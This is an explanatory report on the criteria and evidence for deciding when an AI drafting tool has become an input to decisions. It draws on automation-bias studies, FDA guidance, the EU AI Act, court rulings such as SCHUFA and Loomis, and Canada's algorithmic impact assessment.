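# Criteria for promoting an AI system from drafting aid to decision input

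## What changes when an AI system moves from drafting to advising

An AI system is promoted when it gains more influence over decisions, whether or not anyone approved the change. Hospitals, courts, police forces, welfare offices and employers often bring in AI to write letters, case notes and summaries of long files, which a person reads, corrects and signs. Some months later, the same people may be reading the summary instead of the file, or the software may have a new button that produces a recommendation. The AI's output then helps decide who gets a benefit, a hospital bed or bail. Errors can also do more harm, since a clumsy sentence in a letter takes a minute to fix, but a wrong recommendation that nobody catches can leave an applicant without the benefit.

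A gate is a point at which an institution refuses a promotion unless stated evidence meets a standard that the institution fixed in advance.

### Four roles

A city office that decides applications for emergency rent assistance could use an AI system in four ways. As a drafting aid, the system writes the letter telling an applicant which payslips are missing, and a caseworker checks and sends it. Nobody intends the letter to affect the decision. As a decision input, the system gives the caseworker a summary of the file and an eviction risk score, and the office expects her to weigh both alongside everything else she knows. When the system's output is a default that a person must act to reverse, the system marks each application "grant" or "refuse", and the mark takes effect on Friday unless a caseworker changes it. When the decision is delegated, the system grants or refuses small claims,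 and a caseworker looks at a claim only if the applicant complains.

A decision input leaves the application pending until the caseworker decides it, whereas a default puts the software's proposed outcome into effect if she is absent or too overworked to act.

AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the American Medical Association's coding panel revised in May 2026, uses a similar scale to sort medical AI for the codes that describe doctors' services. "Assistive" software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion. "Augmentative" software produces a score, index or category. "Autonomous" software reaches its own conclusion and has three levels. At the first, a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation. At the second, a doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At the third, the action starts automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes.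 Software at the first level counts as autonomous even though its advice has no effect until a doctor accepts it, because the label describes how the software reaches its conclusion. In the rent office, that software would be a decision input. Even assistive software is closer to a decision input than to a drafting aid, since its outputs help doctors diagnose and treat patients. An approver who reads only the label can easily get the software's role wrong.

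Scales of this kind go back at least to 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, one of which gives the human a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale implies more automation always means less human control, and proposes treating the two as separate dimensions. The objection matters especially for defaults, because under the same default a caseworker with three days, a telephone and the authority to overturn the mark has a good deal of control, while one with ninety seconds per file has very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator to observer, and lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question when the user is an approver.

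### How a promotion happens

An AI system sometimes moves from drafting to advising through a product change, as when a supplier's update adds a risk score to what used to be a summary. An instruction to staff can have the same effect without any change to the software. If a manager asks caseworkers to write a justification whenever they depart from the score, disagreeing with it becomes more work than agreeing. The change can also come from habit, as in Spain, where police officers seldom changed the risk scores that the VioGén system produced for women reporting violence by a partner.

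The same software can therefore have different roles in two offices. Suppose caseworkers in a city's northern office read the file, decide, and then use the AI summary to write up their reasons, while caseworkers in the southern office read the summary and decide from it. The software is a drafting aid in the northern office and a decision input in the southern one, so approving the product would not establish whether either use is acceptable.

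An institution can sensibly approve an AI system only for a specific context of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines this as the specific role and scope of an AI model in addressing a question. The description should include whether other evidence will help to answer the same question. FDA then rates the risk on two scales. Model influence is how much the AI output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm follows if the decision is wrong, whatever part the model played.

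Two invented examples show how the scales work. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The maker now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model alone would decide who leaves, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, which makes the overall risk high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI model checks photographs of every vial for the right fill level. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch. That second check reduces the model's influence to low and the overall risk to medium. The difference in influence comes from the checks around the model, which an institution can change.

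FDA leaves the drafting of regulatory submissions outside this framework, provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The exemption therefore depends on the effect of the text, and a draft that begins to shape a safety judgment comes under the framework. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) draws a related distinction between advice whose basis a professional can review independently and advice on which the professional primarily relies.

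### Automation bias and de facto delegation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. In other scenarios, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The students then missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios, more than without alerts, and withheld the safe drug in 64%, compared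 with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

The alerts would still do more good than harm if they were wrong in fewer than about one scenario in three. Each scenario allowed one error of each kind. Counting the two kinds equally, participants made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios with no alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. The one-in-three estimate is rough, because people probably check a system less when it is usually right, and these were students in a simulation. But it shows that whether the benefit of alerts outweighs the harm from automation bias depends on how often the system errs.

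The problem also occurs with trained users and with tools more complex than simple alerts. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, worked through invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

When reliance on an AI system becomes general, it leads to de facto delegation, in which a person formally decides but the AI output determines the outcome. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily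 on a system's recommendations, the institution should presume that the system is operating autonomously and supervise it accordingly.

The Durham example is weaker evidence than it may look, because the briefing gives no figure for how often officers followed the tool. Agreement alone also proves little, since a caseworker who thinks through each case and agrees with a good system 95 times in 100 leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" 95 times without thinking.

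### Counting errors in 100 cases

Before it considers the caseworker, the rent office needs to know how often the system itself is wrong. Suppose the office runs the system on 100 old applications whose outcomes it already knows, and the system flags the households it rates as likely to face eviction.

| | Faced eviction | Did not face eviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
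| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A false positive is a flag on a household that was not in danger, and a false negative is a failure to flag one that was. Sensitivity is the share of households in danger that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe households that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%.

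The system is right in 88 cases of 100, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right in 80. When most cases are safe, overall accuracy hides the errors that matter. It also hides how often the flags a caseworker sees are false, which here is 8 of 24, or one in three. Lowering the score at which the system raises a flag would catch more of the endangered households but also produce more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and a missed eviction plainly does more harm than an unnecessary phone call.

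The system's errors become the office's errors only if the caseworker doesn't catch them. She commits an error of commission if she accepts a false positive, and an error of omission if she overlooks a household in danger because the system didn't flag it.

The measured sensitivity also depends on chance, because only 20 of the 100 households faced eviction and a different 20 might have given a different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the office repeated the test many times on fresh samples and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true sensitivity. For 16 households caught out of 20, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives an interval from 58% to 92%, so an office that needs a sensitivity of at least 75% has not shown that the system meets that requirement. With 320 caught out of 400, the sensitivity is still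 80%, but the interval narrows to between 76% and 84%, which is entirely above the required 75%.

### Two questions for every gate

Every gate must include tests of whether the output is good enough for this use and whether people decide better with it than without it. Testing the system on its own can show only whether the output is good enough, so the gate also needs a test that compares the decisions of people who have the system with those of people who don't.

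A language model can be good at identifying medical conditions on its own without helping people identify them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors and said what might be wrong and what to do about it. The trial randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. People not assigned a model did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

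The loss happened in two places. First, people gave only part of the necessary information at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Second, people often failed to carry the right suggestion into their final answer. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which a second AI model played the patient predicted any of this. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may well get more information from users, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the reason for testing people separately still holds.

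Despite the result of that trial, AI assistance improves people's performance on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61). But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Adding a person to a strong system can therefore lower the quality of the result. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, points to one reason, which is that some reviewers accept suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle. An institution may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as accountability,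 but it cannot assume that doing so improves accuracy.

An office also cannot assume that the average effect applies to it. The narrow interval around 0.53 describes the mean across many experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that individual results varied widely with the task and the way people and AI divided the work. A particular office's result could be well above the mean or below zero.

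A promotion review begins when an institution recognises that a draft has become an input to a decision. The institution sets the standard of proof before anyone has seen a result, then tests the system alone, and then tests the people who will use it. Most of the evidence for this last step comes from courts and clinics. If the system passes, the institution gives it the new role in stages, keeps measuring how much staff rely on it, and stays ready to withdraw the role.

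## Recognising when a draft has become an input to a decision

Staff seldom announce that they have begun to base decisions on the system's drafts. The software, the job titles and the signature on the letter stay the same, and the institution still calls the system a writing tool. An approver who waits for someone to request the system's promotion will miss cases where staff have already made it a decision input through habit.

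### Doctors who answer patients with AI drafts

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use language models to draft replies before the doctor opens the message. Although these replies look like correspondence, they often contain a clinical decision, such as telling the patient to wait, change a dose or go to the emergency department.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, compared doctors' replies with and without drafts from GPT-4. Six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, first by themselves and later by editing the drafts. They considered 58% of the drafts fit to send unedited, but judged that 7.1% could cause severe harm if sent that way and 0.6% could cause a death, usually because the draft did not tell the patient to get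 help urgently. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the doctors had written alone. The doctors' own replies were shorter and gave more instructions, while the drafts gave more background, much of which remained after editing. Longer replies might serve some patients better, but the drafts had changed the advice as well as the wording.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether doctors catch plainly wrong AI drafts. Twenty primary-care physicians worked through a simulated inbox in which four of the AI drafts contained planted errors. On average they missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. The test was small and artificial, and a doctor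 who knows the patient might notice more.

Studies of real inboxes are more reassuring. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer messages. In the examples the researchers gave, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but rewrote the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

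Clinicians in early pilots may have edited so much because the drafts were poor, and drafts have since improved. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from the hospital record system Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while the hospital's own setups using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing (about 1.4 on a four-point scale of effort, against 2.4 for Epic's). The study did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, but doctors who have to rewrite most drafts will read them closely, and that is harder to keep up when almost every draft can be sent unchanged. The weak influence found in early pilots may therefore not last, and a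 hospital that relied on those pilots to classify its tool as a drafting aid should review that classification after each change of model.

### What a summary leaves out

A person correcting a letter can see every sentence in it, but a summary can also mislead by leaving out a fact, which the reader can't notice without going back to the source.

In 2024, the UK Home Office tested a tool built on GPT-4 that summarised transcripts of asylum interviews. The interview is often the main evidence in a claim, and a caseworker reads the transcript to judge whether the person's account is credible and whether return would be dangerous. According to the department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. Staff removed 9% of the summaries before caseworkers saw them, because they were inaccurate or lacked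 references to the transcript. Fewer than half of the people who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information.

The Home Office presented the tool as help for caseworkers, who still made every decision. Yet the 23 minutes saved presumably came from time they would otherwise have spent reading the transcript, where they would find a contradiction or a detail that supports the claim. Time savings and users' opinions can't show whether the summaries changed any decisions to grant or refuse a claim. To measure that, the department would have to give the same transcripts to two groups of caseworkers, one with summaries and one without, and compare their decisions. Faulty summaries were also removed from the pilot, so caseworkers would see more errors in ordinary use unless someone kept checking every summary against its transcript.

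*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large the effect of a summary can be. In an experiment with shoppers, those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews, even though nobody had asked the software to recommend a purchase. The gap could be a good deal smaller for an asylum caseworker, since a shopper has little at stake and no training in reading evidence.

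*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a review of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, classes case summarisation as a low-risk administrative task that hospitals can adopt soon with standard quality checks. It also warns that a model's authoritative tone can give clinicians a false sense of security. The low-risk label suits a summary filed after the meeting, but it fits less well when the summary is circulated beforehand, because it may be all that some of the specialists read about the patient.

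### Writing assistants and the writer's own opinion

A draft can also change the mind of the person who finishes it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to hold that view in a survey afterwards. In later experiments on other political questions, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers warned them about the bias.

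People lose nothing by changing their view about social media, and a caseworker has a case file to base hers on. The experiments still give reason to ask when the drafting happens. In the northern rent office, the text comes too late to affect the result, unless writing up the reasons makes a caseworker reconsider. But if a caseworker asks for a draft refusal while she is still unsure, the system supplies arguments for one side when she is most open to them.

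### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, software that advises on diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, and FDA may require the maker to seek its clearance before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The guidance that FDA issued on 29 January 2026 explains how the agency reads the exemption, which covers software for health professionals that meets all four of these criteria:

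1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a continuous glucose trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a discharge summary or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports the professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

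The criteria on data are specific to medicine, but any institution could borrow the ones on recommendations and review. A ranked list of treatment options passes on recommendations, but a specific diagnosis or instruction fails. For review, FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users, list the inputs, describe the method and its validation in plain language, and show what information about the patient is missing. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time and the makers trained the program on 100,000 cases, but it fails because the doctor can't tell what it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent or which variables the advice was based on.

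In another example, a radiologist writes down her findings from an image, and software turns them into a proposed summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this software, provided that a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. If the software also analyses the image itself, it stays under FDA oversight. The law firm Covington reads the example as a sign of openness to AI documentation tools, though it finds FDA's view of the full range of these tools unclear. What matters to an approver is that a document that is called a summary and looks like one now contains a diagnosis. FDA's condition relies on the professional to review the text, and Biro's physicians were also supposed to review their drafts.

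The radiology software benefits from a more lenient enforcement policy that FDA introduced in January 2026. The agency still considers that a single specific output fails the criterion on recommendations, but it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave one answer instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease. Covington points out that this approach seemed to oblige developers to offer a list even when only one option made sense. That is a good reason for the change, because adding treatments no doctor should choose does not make advice easier to judge. However, FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so in practice the developer decides. Hospitals should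 also not mistake the leniency for approval, because FDA will not have examined the software.

FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion on review, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. The leniency can apply to a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not if the program does so for acute back pain after an accident. It can also apply to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not specify the cutoff between those two time frames. In 2022 the agency had placed urgency under the criterion on recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, confirm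 that urgency still counts after its move to the criterion on review.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics conference. That citation is weak, but there is better evidence, including the prescribing experiment in which students followed false alerts despite a warning to check them. The experiment does not establish that urgency makes the bias worse, but this seems likely because reviewing takes time, and the same would hold for any overloaded caseworker.

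### More advice without prior review

Marty Makary, who announced the revised guidance as FDA commissioner, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables, decision support tools* also reports his argument that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation. He was speaking about wearable devices, the subject of a second guidance issued the same day. The argument would be weak for summaries, since the shoppers in Alessa's experiment also received only information.

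Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* describes both documents as letting more products reach the market without prior review, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and point to risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. FDA did not seek public comment beforehand, and Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the agency had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) argues that "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility" and warns that recommendations could therefore gain more authority than their evidence supports while physicians remain liable.

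A score can determine whether a patient gets treatment even if it comes with no recommendation. In opioid prescribing, NarxCare gives clinicians a proprietary score for a patient's overdose risk. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes how such tools have bypassed FDA review and cites mounting reports of doctors denying patients pain treatment because of a score. These reports can't establish how often this happens or how many of the refusals were mistaken.

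Generative AI makes the review criterion harder to meet. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that language models fail it if it is taken seriously. A clinician can't inspect the computation that produced the advice, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. A citation may be invented, or it may be real but not support the claim. The argument is strong for a diagnosis but weaker for a summary, because a caseworker can check each statement against the page it came from without understanding the model. This is why the missing references in the Home Office pilot mattered. However, references don't show her what the summary left out. To find omissions she has to read the file, and then the summary saves her little time.

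In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which offers a better way to spot a change of role. It sorts software by activity into four levels, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists as non-directive, action directing, action taking with professional supervision, and fully autonomous. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA suggests that directiveness may be a matter of degree. Text becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more concerned with action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA also asks about conversations that begin with information and drift towards instructions. An approver can apply these criteria by reading the system's summaries, without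 knowing anything about the software.

FDA's discussion paper has no legal force and leaves open which AI functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. They may be right about testing the product, but a maker is badly placed to notice that the doctors on one ward have stopped opening the record.

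### The European exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. They include assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits and helping officials to examine asylum claims. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, among other duties. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers four kinds of task:

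- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a finished letter
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing a file or translating documents

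A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or financial situation.

In an EU city, the rent office could use AI to sort payslips and correct the grammar of letters without entering the high-risk category. Its eviction risk score would be profiling, and so high-risk even if caseworkers ignored it. The summary is harder to classify because it materially influences the outcome in the southern office, although it looks preparatory because reading comes before deciding. The wording of Article 6(3) leaves room for argument about whether fitting one of the four descriptions is enough to keep a system out of the high-risk category.

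The provider makes the first assessment, based on the purpose it intends for the system. It must document that assessment before putting the system on the market and, under the Act as adopted, must register the system. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. A city that bought a summarising tool and gradually began using it to decide claims could therefore take on the legal duties of the company that made it.

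The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these high-risk rules to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk. Anyone who relies on the exemption should check the date in force and any guidelines issued since.

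### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the result. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects.

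In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held (case C-634/21) that the credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that applicants would be left without an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not owe them one, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

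Under the ruling, the role of a score depends on what its recipients do with it. SCHUFA could be making decisions without having changed its software, because lenders had come to follow its scores. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score, and a poor score that nearly always leads to refusal is an easy case. The ruling also does not settle whether the same reasoning covers a written summary, which contains no probability and leaves more for the reader to interpret. The difference between a score and a summary hardly matters for an institution's own gate. If caseworkers nearly always refuse when the summary sounds doubtful, it has at least become a decision input and may amount to de facto delegation.

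### A risk score with written warnings

Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the tool's developer kept its method secret, the scores described groups rather than him, and the tool took account of sex.

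The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on using such scores within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings, which tell the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores
- the scores rest on data about groups
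- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- users must monitor such tools and keep them up to date

The court also noted that the developers had made COMPAS to help prison and probation services decide on treatment and supervision, not for sentencing. Courts had therefore begun using it for a more consequential purpose before the warnings came.

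A judge who is warned that a score has faults still doesn't know how far to discount it. The requirement to give independent reasons is more useful because a higher court can examine those reasons. But the court can't tell whether the judge arrived at them before or after seeing the score. A judge who has seen "high risk" can nearly always find support for a long sentence in the facts of a serious crime.

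### What each test can miss

| Test | What it looks at | How an unannounced promotion gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | The maker's intention, and whether a professional could review the basis | Professionals who could check the advice stop doing so |
| Article 6(3) | The provider's intended purpose, profiling and influence on outcomes | Staff decide from a summary that the provider sold as preparatory |
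| SCHUFA | How strongly the recipient draws on the score | Nobody has measured reliance |
| *Loomis* | Written warnings and the judge's stated reasons | The score suggests the result, and the reasons come later |

Stated purpose is the easiest criterion to check, but the least reliable guide to how staff actually use a draft. It would not distinguish the northern rent office from the southern one. The ability to review is a better guide, since a caseworker who has neither the file nor the time to check a summary must be relying on it. But people who can review a draft do not always do so, as the drafts that Biro's physicians sent unedited show.

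Actual reliance is what separates the two offices, and it is the right basis for the final judgment. It is also the slowest to establish, since it takes months of records to interpret how often staff override the output. An institution therefore needs some quicker signs that tell it when to start looking. A yes to any of these questions is enough to open a promotion review, though not to conclude that anyone has done something wrong:

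1. Do staff read the AI text before the source, or instead of it? Watching five people work for a morning will usually settle this.
2. Does the text contain a score, a ranking, a likely answer or a next step, whatever the supplier calls the product?
3. Has an update, a new template or a changed prompt made the text more specific, more personal or more concerned with action?
4. Have managers raised caseloads or cut the time per case because of the tool, so that staff could no longer read the source if they wanted to?
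5. Do the written reasons for decisions repeat the AI's phrases, or a mistake that appears only in the AI text?
6. Must staff explain themselves when they depart from the text but not when they follow it?
7. Has another team, or another stage of the process, started to use text that the institution approved for a different purpose?
8. If the system were down for a week, would staff expect some cases to come out differently, and not just later?

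## Setting the standard of proof before testing

Before anyone sees a test result, an institution reviewing a system for promotion should decide how much evidence it will require. People who have seen a result tend to find reasons why it is good enough. When the rent office's system catches 16 of 20 households facing eviction, a manager who has already paid for the software will point out that 80% is more than the required 75%, even though the confidence interval extends well below 75%. If the office had written down before the test that the whole interval must lie above 75%, the result would clearly have fallen short.

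The written standard should state the decision, the measure of success, the pass mark, the number of test cases and what happens if the system fails. Choosing the measure in advance matters as much as choosing the pass mark, because a system tested on ten statistics will usually look good on at least one.

### The FDA's seven steps

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance divides this work into seven steps. FDA wrote it for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It illustrates the first three steps with the example of Drug A, whose maker wants a model to pick the trial participants who can skip 24 hours in hospital.

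The company first defines the question, in this case which participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose. It then describes the context of use. The model would predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other facts recorded before treatment, and sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups.

The third step is to combine model influence and decision consequence into a rating of model risk. The risk is high for Drug A because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could be fatal. The consequence rating should reflect both the likelihood and severity of harm. Both ratings are needed because a model that controls a trivial choice can do little damage, and when a model plays a small part in a grave choice, other evidence can reveal its mistakes. A doctor's check before discharge would lower the model's influence, as the batch samples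 do for Drug B, but not if the doctor simply signs every discharge form.

In the fourth step, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible in this use. FDA wants stricter pass marks for high-risk models. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, for instance by coming from a different trial or health system. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the output, the company should test the person and the AI together.

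FDA sets no pass mark for Drug A. Its example stops after the risk rating, on the grounds that the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many participants the model may wrongly send home, which is the hardest question. FDA urges companies to discuss their testing plan with the agency before carrying it out.

The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results and any departure from the plan. Excluding forty participants with missing laboratory values may be sensible, but readers need to know whether the company decided to do so after seeing how the model handled them.

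Finally, the company and FDA judge whether the model is adequate for the use. If the evidence falls short, the company can:

- reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence
- test more rigorously or add more data for building the model
- add controls that limit the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the proposed use

A retest after repairs needs new cases. If developers study the test errors, adjust the model and run it on the same cases, those cases have become part of the development data and the second result will be too favourable.

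None of this normally applies to a company that uses AI only to write its submission. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a similar tool at FDA called Elsa, a language model that helps staff with support tasks such as writing and summarising reports. The guidance is for companies and other interested parties, so it sets no test for when an FDA reviewer starts to rely on Elsa's summary of a study.

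### Whether the guidance is final

The guidance still appears to be a draft. In mid-2026, FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and the FDA entry in the US health department's guidance database both listed it as a draft. Comments closed in April 2025, and no final version had turned up by November 2026.

The draft's main ideas have survived so far. In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles, and FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists a clear context of use and risk-based performance assessment among them. But several people behind FDA's AI plans have left, including Commissioner Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact at FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner,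 said AI remained a top priority. An institution outside the drug industry can use the draft's steps whether or not FDA finalises it, since even the final version would not bind anyone.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how many safeguards an automated system needs. Its rules apply to systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

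The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage, puts the project at one of four impact levels: little or none (up to 25%), moderate (26% to 50%), high (51% to 75%) or very high (76% and over).

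One point on one safeguard question can change what a department has to do. Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 62 safeguard points it would get the deduction, fall to 76.5 risk points (45%) and move to Level II, but with 61 it would stay at Level III.

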